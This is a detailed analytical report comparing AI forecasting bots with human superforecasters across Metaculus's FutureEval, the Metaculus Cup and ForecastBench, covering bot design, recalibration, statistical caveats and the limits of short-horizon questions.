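The same distinction explains most of the difference between the leaderboard's date of June 2027 and the almost level team contest in early 2026. The leaderboard tests single models with a simple prompt, while the bot team combines ten systems, each a model with a scaffold built for forecasting. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) calls such systems "AI superforecasters".

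By a rough calculation, these additions could bring the crossing date forward by about a year. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of model progress, which would move the date from June 2027 to September 2026. In Spring, combining ten bots gained about 3 points over using the best one alone, which is worth another three to four months. The bot team would then draw level in about May or June 2026, close to the start of the Summer season. The close fit is partly luck, since each of these figures could easily be off by several months.

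Metaculus didn't expect the teams to be level so soon. In May 2026 it wrote that bots might soon approach the level of individual Pros, though not that of the Pro team. Both sides had already submitted their Spring forecasts by then. When the results came out, the bot team was almost level with the Pro team, but nine of the ten Pros still ranked above every individual bot.

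## How the bots work and what raises their scores

A bot's program regularly checks Metaculus for new questions and downloads each one with its background and the rules for resolving it. The rules matter as much as the news. For example, one question from Spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file papers before 15 March for a public sale of its shares, and a report that the company was preparing to file would not have counted as a filing.

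The bot then searches for recent news and summarizes it. A language model uses the question and the summary to write out its reasoning and give a probability. The same model can give a different answer each time, so most bots repeat this step and combine the answers.

Some makers adjust the combined forecast. They may recalibrate it to correct for consistent overconfidence or underconfidence, or limit how close it can get to 0% or 100%. The program then checks the format and sends the forecast and its reasoning to Metaculus.

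### The plain version

Most Metac Bots do little more than these basic steps, running one search and then a short prompt five times. Metaculus has published the prompt for yes-or-no questions, which casts the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview. It includes the question and its rules, the news summary, the date, and a statement that the criteria have not yet been met. That statement should discourage the model from treating the question as already settled.

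Before the model gives a number, it has to write how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, a scenario that leads to No and a scenario that leads to Yes. For example, if OpenAI had not filed when its question opened, the status quo outcome would be No. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This pushes the model towards No, which is the answer to most binary questions.

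With a strong enough model, this simple program used to be very hard to beat. In the first quarter of 2025, a Metac Bot running OpenAI's o1 won the tournament. Wilson and Bash, reporting on that quarter for Metaculus, concluded that the base model mattered most and that prompts and other code added only marginal gains. But most bot makers had avoided o1 because of its cost, so it was unclear how much good prompts and code could improve its results.

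The best Metac Bot came 2nd in the next quarter but only 18th in Spring 2026, the first season with no Metac Bot in the top ten. It still finished above 94 of the 111 bots from outside makers, though it ran just one search and had a short prompt. Some of those 94 had missed many questions, but a custom scaffold clearly did not guarantee a good result.

### GreeneiBot2 and nostreambot

GreeneiBot2, which won the Spring season, does much more research than a Metac Bot. Its maker says it runs several searches in parallel, using AskNews, two models from the search company Perplexity, and GPT-5 with web search. It also opens the web pages linked in the question's rules, takes screenshots and has a model read them. That could help when the number that decides the question appears only in a chart, where a text search would miss it.

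For numeric questions, GreeneiBot2 builds its probability curve from percentiles and can add spikes at particular values. In a question about petrol prices, for example, the 10th percentile is the price that the true figure has a 10% chance of falling below. The bot checks each forecast against Metaculus's format rules and combines several runs. Metaculus passed on this description without claiming that any part of it explained the win. The top ten bots' scores were also too close to show that GreeneiBot2 was the best of them.

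The best open-source bot, Jan Flatley-Feldman's nostreambot, came 11th. It takes the median of forecasts from several leading models. Flatley-Feldman included Grok among them because its forecasts are less correlated with those of the other models. The bot gets its research from AskNews and Grok's own search.

On numeric questions, nostreambot draws a smooth curve through the points that the models supply. The curve gives the probability that the answer is below each value, so it must never slope downwards. Nostreambot uses a method called PCHIP, which prevents the downward slopes that ordinary smoothing can produce. Flatley-Feldman borrowed the method from another bot, Panshul42.

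Hobbyists built seven of the top ten Spring bots, including two of the top three. Metaculus found that top-ten bots across the seasons took from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work to develop.

### Models, reasoning effort and prompts

The clearest evidence on what raises scores comes from Metac Bots that differ in only one respect. In Spring, Metaculus ran eight language models at both standard and higher reasoning effort. Higher effort lets a model write out more reasoning before it answers. The table shows average peer scores against the other Metac Bots for three of the eight models.

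| Model | Higher effort | Standard effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.32 | 4.56 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.94 | 6.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.62 | 6.47 |

The higher effort setting won in all eight pairs. If effort made no difference, each pair would be a coin toss, and the higher setting would win all eight about once in 256 tries (p = 0.004). The evidence is a little weaker than that because every pair answered the same questions. If long reasoning happened to help on those questions, it would have helped all eight higher-effort bots at once.

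Effort seems to matter about as much as the choice among leading models. GPT-5.1 gained almost 7 points from the higher effort setting, while the three models in the table were less than 3 points apart at that setting. Their confidence intervals overlapped, so Metaculus did not declare a best model.

Changing the prompt has had less reliable effects. Metaculus used an automated search to look for a better prompt for the older model GPT-4.1, judging each candidate by how close its forecasts came to the community prediction. The new prompt did better than the old one on that test but worse on live questions in Fall 2025, where it averaged 2.76 points and the old prompt averaged 4.71, over about 350 questions each. One possible reason is that the search favored prompts whose forecasts matched community predictions that were sometimes out of date.

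However, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came seventh of the 65 Metac Bots in Spring, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at standard effort. Prompts can probably help, but a bot maker needs live results to know which prompts work. Metaculus also tried having a model forecast as several personalities, with little or no improvement.

Some makers train the model itself on resolved questions. The company Mantic, whose bot came fourth in Spring, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b this way and tested it on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. On a scale where 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. This was a backtest, though, and Mantic's live results may have come from a different model.

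### Search

The eleven Metac Bots that ran DeepSeek-R1 in Spring differed only in their search setups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro had the highest average at 3.47 points, with a 95% interval from −2.04 to 8.99. AskNews was next at 3.23. Metaculus concluded that no search provider was clearly better than another and that noise could explain the differences. In its earlier tests, the top provider changed from season to season.

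That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Three setups, two using the search company Exa and one using Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 95% intervals entirely below that of AskNews. Such intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, so intervals that don't overlap are fairly strong evidence of a difference. With eleven setups, one such result could be luck, but three suggest that some kinds of search really were worse.

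One of the eleven bots did no research, and even its interval overlapped with that of AskNews. Search can still help, though. In a live test by its developers, AIA Forecaster's Brier score was 3.6 times as high without search, which is much worse. The Metac Bots' single search may have missed the useful pages too often for a model like DeepSeek-R1 to benefit clearly.

Agentic search, in which the model reads the first results and decides what to look for next, may be a better approach. It did better than a single search in AIA Forecaster's tests, and in Fall 2025 a Metac Bot with agentic search came 10th, while the best plain one came 14th. Metaculus also cites an experiment with several forecasts of the same question, in which the share of cases where another model had to settle a large disagreement fell from 21% to 6% with agentic search.

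*Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026), which draws on interviews with 15 bot makers who won prizes in Fall 2025 or Spring 2026, gives an example of what persistent research can achieve. One maker, whose bot had finished in the top five, described a question about how many cities a website would show. The bot took a screenshot of the site and counted 29 dots. It then found that the page dated from 2022 and that, according to LinkedIn, its author had changed jobs around the time the updates stopped. It concluded that the site was unlikely to change and gave 29 a probability of 90%. The maker said the forecast went very well.

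A lot of data is hard for bots to get. Some of it appears only after someone clicks through several filters on an interactive dashboard, and search engines don't find it. One maker wanted plywood prices from Home Depot but found them hard to collect automatically and worried about being banned. Several makers got around such problems by giving a model control of a web browser or by writing code to fetch particular data.

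Makers could also use human judgement. Several had used the community prediction as a starting point until Metaculus cut off bots' access to it, partly to test bots where no consensus is available. Some still look at prediction markets, but the bot then has to notice if a market's deadline or definition differs from the question's, which one maker said was difficult to do well.

### What scaffolding adds

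The top five custom bots in Fall 2025 beat a plain bot using the same model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 peer points per question. Metaculus estimates that the best models improve by 0.9 points a month, so this lead equals 6 to 12 months of progress. Metaculus puts it at nine months, the middle of that range.

The estimate overstates how much a scaffold helps a typical maker. It uses only the top five of 134 entries, which were probably lucky as well as good, and leaves out the makers whose scaffolds helped little or not at all. It also covers each scaffold as a whole, so it doesn't show which parts helped.

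Complicated scaffolds often disappointed the people Dhawka and colleagues interviewed. One maker had six bots forecast a low, a middle and a high scenario, then split each of these into three again, making 54 forecasts per question. The resulting bot was one of the less competitive in the group. Another maker doubled or tripled the text the models processed, with little improvement. The maker of the bot that counted the dots said that "every time I try and do something fancy, it's worse" than letting the model work alone.

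This maker's own bot was not simple, since it could analyse images and look up an author's career. Perhaps giving the model better information helps more than adding elaborate rules for handling its answers. The interviews can't establish this, because the researchers spoke only to prize winners and did not test the bots' parts separately. But one bot in the top 15 used a single model and did not combine forecasts.

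### Recalibration

If a bot's 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time, its maker can lower them before submission. Platt scaling is a standard method for this. It works with the odds, which for a probability p are p/(1 − p), and produces a corrected probability q:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

The maker picks the values of a and b that would have given the best scores on earlier questions. A value of b below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence, and a value above 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. A negative a lowers every forecast, which helps if the bot tends to give Yes too high a probability.

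Suppose a is 0 and b is 0.6. For a forecast of 90%, the odds are 9 and their natural logarithm is 2.20. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.32, which converts back to a probability of 79%. A forecast of 10% becomes 21%, and 50% stays the same. If the bot also leaned towards Yes and a were −0.2 to correct for that, the 90% would become 75%.

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bot forecasts from the first half of 2025, which improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on binary questions (p = 0.0005) and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus called these gains small, but because the Brier score squares errors, 0.016 is what a forecaster would gain by removing an error of about 13 percentage points on every question, or an error of 40 points on one question in ten.

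The gain depends on how badly calibrated the bot was, and newer models may have less to correct. A bot maker also needs many resolved questions to estimate a and b. With too few, the correction will mostly reflect luck.

Some makers instead use a fixed rule, known as extremizing, that always pushes forecasts away from 50%. This helps only if the bot is underconfident. In the Spring survey of bot makers, bots that did this tended to score lower, though the result was not quite significant even before correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

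### Caps

A cap changes only the most extreme forecasts. Suppose a bot would have said 0.1%, but its maker doesn't let it go below 2%. If the event doesn't happen, the cap lowers the bot's score by about 2 points, since 100 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.999) is −1.9. If the event does happen, the cap raises the score by 300 points. The cap therefore raises the bot's total score if more than about one in 157 of the events it would have put at 0.1% happen.

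A bot that sometimes misreads a question could easily be wrong that often. A cap would slightly lower a very reliable bot's score on each extreme forecast, so the best cap depends on how often the bot makes bad mistakes.

### What the surveys can show

Metaculus surveys bot makers after each season and compares their answers with their bots' scores. It received 39 replies for Fall 2025, 29 from prize winners and 10 from others.

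For Spring, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* reported on 48 makers whose bots competed in the main tournament. The correlations with average score use the 42 bots that answered at least 100 questions. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The table compares some findings from the two seasons.

| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caps forecasts | r = 0.48 among winners | r = −0.03 |
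| Calculates base rates rigorously | r = 0.38 among winners | r = 0.02 |
| Number of research sources | r = 0.42 | r = 0.19 |
| Development time | r = 0.08 | r = 0.32 |
| Model calls per question | about 28 for winners, 7 for others | r = 0.20 |
| Looks up similar questions | 34% of winners, none of the others | r = 0.34 |

Capping and using base rates (how often similar events have happened in the past) both looked promising in Fall, when the figures covered only winners, but had almost no relationship with scores in Spring. Looking up similar questions held up best, although the Fall figure covers only questions that had already resolved, while the Spring figure also covers prediction markets.

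Of the 33 bot features Metaculus tested in Spring, four had a p-value below 0.05: using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, looking up similar questions, collecting data directly from web pages, and spending more hours on development. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two such results even if none of the features were related to scores.

Metaculus used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to adjust for the number of tests. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests, 33, and divides it by its rank. The GPT-5.4 result had the smallest p-value, 0.007. The adjustment raised it to 0.24, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, and none of the 33 features passed.

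Some of these features may still help. With about 40 bots, a single feature would have needed a correlation of roughly 0.48 to pass on its own, so the survey could easily have missed moderate effects. Metaculus presents the results mainly as ideas for further testing. It suggests working on research more than on reasoning, and says its advice rests partly on its sense of where the field is heading.

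Even a significant correlation would not show that a feature raises scores. A maker who pays for 28 model calls per question can probably also afford better models and may spend more time fixing bugs, and any of these could explain the higher scores. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since a maker whose bot is doing well has good reason to spend more money and time on it.

The survey was also mandatory for prize winners but optional for everyone else. The losing bot makers who replied may have been unusually committed, which would hide some of the differences between winners and losers. The survey provides little evidence about whether common features help, because few bots lack them. For example, most bots combine several forecasts because Metaculus's free template already does this.

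To find out whether a feature raises a bot's score, someone has to run the same bot with and without it, as Metaculus did with reasoning effort. Caps would be easy to test because Metaculus could apply different caps to past forecasts and calculate the new scores without running any bots.

### Why makers struggle to test their bots

One bot maker told Dhawka and colleagues that running a bot cost about $1 per question, so a test on 100 questions cost about $100. Another paid about €3 per question. Even a successful maker can expect only a few thousand dollars in prize money, and a few rounds of testing could use up most of it.

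Such tests are also imprecise, especially with few questions, and one maker relied on only 17. Only two of the makers interviewed described testing their bots on past questions. Most read the bot's output and judged whether it made sense, focusing on forecasts that looked strange or differed from the community's.

MiniBench, Metaculus's two-week contest, is a cheaper source of live results. Metaculus reports that 54% of the bot makers it surveyed found MiniBench useful for improving their bots. But one maker interviewed thought many of its questions depended too much on chance to show whether a change had worked. The lack of good tests helps explain why makers give each other conflicting advice, and Metaculus expects that some of this advice reflects common misperceptions.

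### How bots fail

Simple mistakes can lower a bot's score more than weak reasoning does. Flatley-Feldman found that nostreambot lost 80 points on one question because of a units error, and about 150 more by missing 10 questions. Together, those losses exceed the 193-point gap between 8th and 10th place in Spring. According to Metaculus, another bot maker lost about $500 in prize money because of one bug in how the bot handled a rare question format.

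A bot makes a unit error when, for example, a question asks for an answer in thousands of vehicles and the bot answers in single vehicles. It then puts almost all of its probability far from the true value.

Bots sometimes treat an open question as already settled. One interviewed maker gave the example of a question on whether Google's share price would rise above a certain level. The bot found that the price had been above that level before and was almost certain of Yes, although the question was about the future. Another maker's bot mixed up years and thought an upcoming date in May had already passed.

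If a bot gives 99% to Yes, its rivals all give 70% to No, and the answer is No, the bot scores −425. Even GreeneiBot2 would have needed about 22 questions at its average score to make up for that. Metaculus advises bot makers to add an explicit check for questions that are still open.

Other faults don't show up as errors. One maker's program sometimes inserted the wrong text into a prompt, and the models still returned an answer that looked normal but was probably much worse. After the same maker changed a prompt for combining several forecasts, the model began making a new forecast without seeing any of the research. Another team found that its bot could fail to submit a forecast without reporting a problem.

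Makers can catch some of these faults by reading their bots' logs, but this is slow. One team estimated that it spent at least half of its development time on logs. The bot that counted the dots produces about 10 megabytes of logs for each forecast, and its maker spends a couple of hours a month reading them.

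## What other contests between AI and top forecasters show

People who claim that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters often cite ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. On 16 July 2026, the institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This is consistent with the close results of FutureEval's 2026 seasons, but the institute compares people with AI very differently.

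### How ForecastBench works

The institute releases a round of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because many require judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions mostly test the ability to look up numbers and work out base rates, which language models do well.

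Scores run from 0 to 100. The institute takes the square root of a forecaster's Brier score, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. Someone who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

The people and the AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions it subtracts the Brier score of the market's own price on the day the forecasts were due. According to *The Copier Line*, the superforecasters' median forecast has a Brier score of 0.0830 on the market questions that have resolved, compared with 0.1003 for the market. Their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173, which means they had less error than the market. The institute then adds back the average market error over all its questions, about 0.077, and converts the total to the 100-point scale:

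(1 − √(0.077 − 0.0173)) × 100 ≈ 75.6

An AI system's market score likewise depends on how far it beat or trailed the market on its own questions. So the comparison is between how much each side improved on the market price, with one side forecasting in 2024 and the other in 2026.

### The July result

The best AI system came from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and gives the final probability. Cassi also competes in FutureEval, where Metaculus ranked its bot sixth in the Spring 2026 season.

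In July, superforecasters still ranked first overall. Cassi was behind them by a margin that chance could easily explain (one-sided p = 0.41). Two entries from xAI, which makes the Grok models, had p-values of 0.15 and 0.16, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. A system as good as the superforecasters would fall at least as far behind as DeepMind's did about one time in seven. DeepMind's gap isn't statistically significant, but it is weaker support for equality than Cassi's result.

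By the autumn, the gap between superforecasters and the best specialised AI had almost disappeared. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, put the superforecasters at 68.9 and the AI at 68.8. On this scale, a forecaster who gave every event a 68.9% chance would score 68.9 if they all happened. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61.

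Cassi had already become the first AI system to outscore the superforecasters on market questions, with 76.6 to their 75.6 in August. AI systems did even better on dataset questions. They had matched the superforecasters in May, and by July the institute's preliminary ranking had 17 entries above the superforecasters.

### Human forecasts from 2024

The institute cautioned that the scores could shift as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Its main caveat was that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and carries them forward with a statistical adjustment that it says "grows less reliable over time".

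ForecastBench compares AI with 39 superforecasters, who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved, as had 521 dataset forecasts. The overall score is the simple average of the market and dataset scores, so the 57 questions count as much as the 521 forecasts. *The Copier Line* gives a 95% interval for the superforecasters' market score that converts to about 73 to 80 on the 100-point scale. Cassi's score of 76.6 is near the middle of that range, so its one-point lead is very little evidence that it forecasts better than they do.

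The adjustment also assumes that market prices were as accurate in 2024 as in 2026. If prices have become more accurate, perhaps because bots now trade on them, superforecasters would find it harder to repeat their 2024 advantage over the market. But superforecasters might also forecast better now that they can use AI. The 2024 forecasts can't show which effect is larger.

*The Copier Line* tested whether the 57 questions might have suited people unusually well. Correcting for how certain the market had been on each question only moved the superforecasters' adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the mix of questions doesn't seem to have helped them.

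The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for fall 2026, which would remove most of this uncertainty. Harford wrote in October that the institute was still gathering more human forecasts, and it does not appear to have published any results by early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

The strongest public criticism came from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses. It would lose business if clients believed a cheap AI system was just as good. Readers can still check its arguments, some of which are stronger than others.

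In July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* pointed out that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, and the company cited a randomised trial in which teams consistently did better than individuals. But the benchmark uses the median of all 39 people, so the human side already gains from combining forecasts, if not from discussion. The AI systems also get only one forecast on each market question.

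Good Judgment also argued that many market questions are effectively dataset questions. The institute's own examples included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system still had to forecast these, because no database contained the answers in advance. But past goals and temperatures are a good guide, and finding and using such data is what AI does best. A lead on these questions is a real achievement, but it is little evidence of how AI would handle a new kind of diplomatic crisis. This objection doesn't change Cassi's score, but it weakens the institute's reason for considering it especially important.

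Superforecasters had raised similar doubts in a survey by the institute earlier in the year. Their median prediction was that AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, sooner than AI experts (2030) or the public (2033) expected. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many of those who predicted an early date also thought the milestone wouldn't mean much. One noted that if enough AI systems took the test, one of them would eventually pass by chance.

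### Do the systems just copy the market?

Forecasters on ForecastBench can see a ten-day-old market price for every market question. The institute had found that forecasts from one OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with these prices. Good Judgment complained that nobody had examined whether the top systems were doing more than following these prices.

*The Copier Line*, published in August, looked at 527 entries with enough resolved market questions to test. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Seeing the market price clearly helps simple systems a lot. The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without it, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 71 by just copying the price.

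This result came from adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the day forecasts were due. The analysis describes it as a failure to beat the price the forecasters were shown, but that price was ten days older and less accurate. Where both prices were available, the older one had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Some of the entries may well have improved on the price they saw.

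Two came close to passing the test, Cassi (p = 0.004 before the correction) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). The analysis treats both as fair to test on their own because other people had singled them out beforehand. This reason is more convincing for the superforecasters, because the institute had singled out Cassi for topping a ranking of hundreds of entries that was based on many of the same results. Cassi's p-value is therefore probably too low.

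Copying the market price can't explain why Cassi is level with the superforecasters, because even copying the newer price would score only about 72, several points below either of them. If seeing the price makes the test less meaningful, it does so for both sides, since the superforecasters had the old price too. Some of them used it, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

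Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI only matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market data. The newspaper ran the test after the decisions had been made, but it took steps to keep the outcomes from the AI, and any leak would have improved the AI's score. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they gave a 100% chance of a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%.

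With a forecast of 90%, the AI would have been about 10 points behind on Metaculus's scale for that meeting. But one wrong forecast of 100% would outweigh many gains of that size, and the central bank makes only about eight such decisions a year, so a few correct forecasts are weak evidence that the extra confidence was justified.

Good Judgment's latest comparison, *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), did not include AI. It reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the company's superforecasters on 16 races and 0.101 for the prediction market, assuming that the Democrat wins the undecided Alaska race. About four-fifths of that lead comes from Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, where the superforecasters gave the winning Democrats a higher chance than the market did. They may have judged each state well, or they may have been right once about the national mood.

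### Which objections apply to FutureEval

In the same July post, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human forecasts up to date and noted that the Pros had led every comparison "by a large margin". That was true of the results Metaculus had published by then, but in September Metaculus reported that the Pros had led by only 1.25 points in Spring. The Spring contest used the fresh human forecasts Good Judgment wanted, and its result was much like the one Good Judgment was criticising.

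| Objection | ForecastBench | FutureEval |
|---|---|---|
| The human forecasts are old | Yes, from July 2024 | No, new every season |
| People and AI answered different questions | Yes | No |
| The people worked alone and hardly updated | Yes | No, Pros discuss questions and have three days to revise |
| AI can rely on a market price | Yes, every market question comes with one | Partly, a bot may find one by searching |
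| Many questions depend on looking up data | Yes | Yes |
| The best of many AI entries may be lucky | Yes | Less so, because Metaculus picks the bot team on separate questions |

FutureEval bots can't see the Pros' forecasts or the community prediction, but both bots and Pros can look up a prediction market on the same event. A bot that follows the market closely would score about the same as Pros who do the same. A comparison of the two teams on questions with no market would therefore be useful.

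The objection about data applies to FutureEval almost as much as to ForecastBench, because FutureEval includes questions on petrol prices and global temperatures, which have long published records. The bot team's Spring lead on numeric questions may be chance, but it is consistent with AI being strongest where data is plentiful. If the pattern is real, Metaculus could change which team wins by asking more or fewer numeric questions.

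FutureEval's main disadvantage is its small size. The AI systems on ForecastBench have answered up to 3,076 market questions each, so their scores are much more precise than those of a FutureEval bot with about 100 shared questions. ForecastBench's human scores are much less precise, and collecting more AI results wouldn't improve them.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots enter the Metaculus Cup individually and appear in the same ranking. Each Cup lasts about four months and has around fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Any Metaculus user can enter, so a bot has to beat the best of a large field of volunteers rather than a chosen team of Pros.

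People took the first two places in the Spring 2026 Cup, and a bot from the company Preseen came third, Alexander reported in July. At the time, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning the Summer Cup at 15%. On 20 August, a bot called laertes was first, and bots held five of the top ten places.

| Place on 20 August | Entrant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel | 621 |
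| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 588 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533 |

These figures come from de Neufville. He works with Preseen, but he compared the Cup to an exhibition match and said such results don't prove that bots are as good as human forecasters. The figures were also provisional because the Cup was still running. The next Cup ends on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

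Fifty questions are too few to separate entrants this close. In Spring, the difference between the bot team's and the Pro team's scores had a standard deviation of 18 points across questions. If the difference between two entrants' scores varies by the same amount, luck would typically move their totals apart by 18 × √50, or about 127 points, over fifty questions. The gap between first and fifth place on 20 August was 128 points. Individuals' scores probably vary more than teams' do, so the effect of luck is likely larger than this estimate.

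The rankings also change a lot between Cups. When Alexander checked partway through the summer, only two of the people and two of the bots from the Spring top ten were in the top ten again. One Preseen bot, Preseen-Chestnut, was down in 40th place, though its skill is unlikely to have changed that much in a few months.

The Cup shows that several bots can compete with the best volunteers. A system much worse than the top humans might reach the top ten once through luck, but laertes and manticAI reached it in Spring and were in it again in Summer. Even so, a single win by a bot or a human would be weak evidence about which group forecasts better.

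### Earlier claims based on past events

Some researchers had claimed well before 2026 that AI matched human forecasters, usually after testing a system on questions that had already resolved. In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues tested one on 177 Metaculus questions and reported a Brier score of 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. The system was ahead only after they recalibrated its forecasts, which had originally scored 0.0999, and they didn't recalibrate the crowd's. The researcher Danny Halawi informally tested the system on other questions and couldn't reproduce the result.

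The case for AIA Forecaster was stronger. It scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median, but its developers admitted that some answers had leaked into its search results. They also tested it live on 64 prediction market questions in August 2025, which they said were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

Flahavan notes in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that AIA Forecaster did worse than busy prediction markets, but that combining its forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone. This bears on the copying argument, because a system that only copied the price could not have improved on it. AIA Forecaster's forecasts must have contained information that the price did not reflect.

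### "Equal or beat"

On 19 November 2026, Alexander claimed that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional forecasting questions, meaning short ones that can be clearly settled. Less than two weeks later, Wilson reported a seemingly opposite result, that Pros had beaten bots, but not significantly.

Alexander had been more cautious in an earlier post in July, calling the contest a statistical dead heat. He guessed that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else. He pointed to another Metaculus contest, on financial questions only, in which Preseen's bot had beaten every human. The strong AI results on ForecastBench's dataset questions, many of which are about share prices and economic figures, fit his guess about finance.

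He cited two sources for the stronger wording in November. One was the July announcement, in which the institute said the results supported parity better than an AI lead. The other was an article about the Metaculus Cup that The Economist published on 16 September. Its title makes the narrower claim that AI now beats "some of the best" human forecasters. That could be true even if other people still rank above every bot, as four of the ten Pros did in the Summer FutureEval ranking.

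The results differ partly because the contests compare different competitors. In the Cup, a bot can win by finishing ahead of every individual, and with many bots entered, one may do so by luck. FutureEval's headline result compares two teams, and a team of Pros who discuss their forecasts should be harder to beat than any one of them. A bot could therefore win the Cup in the same season that the Pro team finished ahead of the bot team, without the two results conflicting.

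Wilson and Alexander otherwise differ mostly in emphasis. Wilson's title reports who finished ahead. Alexander's "equal" is a reasonable reading of the pooled FutureEval results for 2026, though those results fit a small but real Pro advantage just as well.

There is less evidence that AI beats top forecasters. Cassi's lead on ForecastBench's market questions is one point, measured against 57 human forecasts from 2024. The Summer Cup standings were provisional and could easily have been due to luck. In FutureEval, where bots and professionals forecast the same questions at the same time, the bot team has not yet finished a season ahead.

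## What short, clearly settled questions leave untested

Every FutureEval question concerns one event or number, settles within months, and comes with published rules for deciding the answer. Metaculus couldn't score a four-month season otherwise. But a minister or a charity director may need to know about events decades away or the effects of a policy nobody has adopted yet, and will usually want reasons as well as a probability. Good Judgment has called for a contest that covers a range of time horizons and includes topics nominated by decision-makers.

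Even writing such questions can take a lot of work. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) argues that forecasting works best with clear definitions, which makes AI a poor subject for it. "Will AI reach human level by 2035?" would need pages of rules before two people could agree on the answer. It helps to ask several overlapping questions, each with its own definition, and combine the answers into an index, but this takes more work and can bore the forecasters.

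### Distant events

A bot maker can find out within a few months how well a bot did on a season's questions. For a question about 2050, the maker would have to wait 24 years, and the bot's language model would be long out of use by then.

Some researchers still publish forecasts that may take decades to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading language models. In September, the median was a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Human experts had given 2% on a similar question a few months earlier. If no catastrophe happens, the experts will score about 4 points higher on Metaculus's scale, but a gap that small on one question would be almost no evidence of who forecast better. The institute cites the models' strong results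 on ForecastBench as a reason to take their forecasts seriously, but those results come from questions that resolve much sooner.

A simulated world can provide answers sooner. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. Computer players played to turn 60, then nine language models read a report on the game and answered questions about later turns. The models' average Brier score was 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead and 0.287 for questions 150 turns ahead. The second score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The nine included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are no longer the best available.

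Better models may not solve this problem. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for ranges of values rather than yes-or-no answers and scored them by adding up the squared error at every possible threshold. More capable models tended to be more accurate on Freeciv forecasts 30 turns ahead (rank correlation 0.67) but less accurate at 210 turns (−0.42).

The researchers found the same reversal in US measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962. Given 12 weeks of case counts, more capable models were better at forecasting two weeks ahead but worse at 16 weeks. They extrapolated the accelerating growth too far, so the top of their forecast range was much too high once the outbreak faded. On simulated data that grew in a straight line before a crash, the more capable models did better, as one would normally expect.

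In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s. It wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them but followed the trend anyway, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

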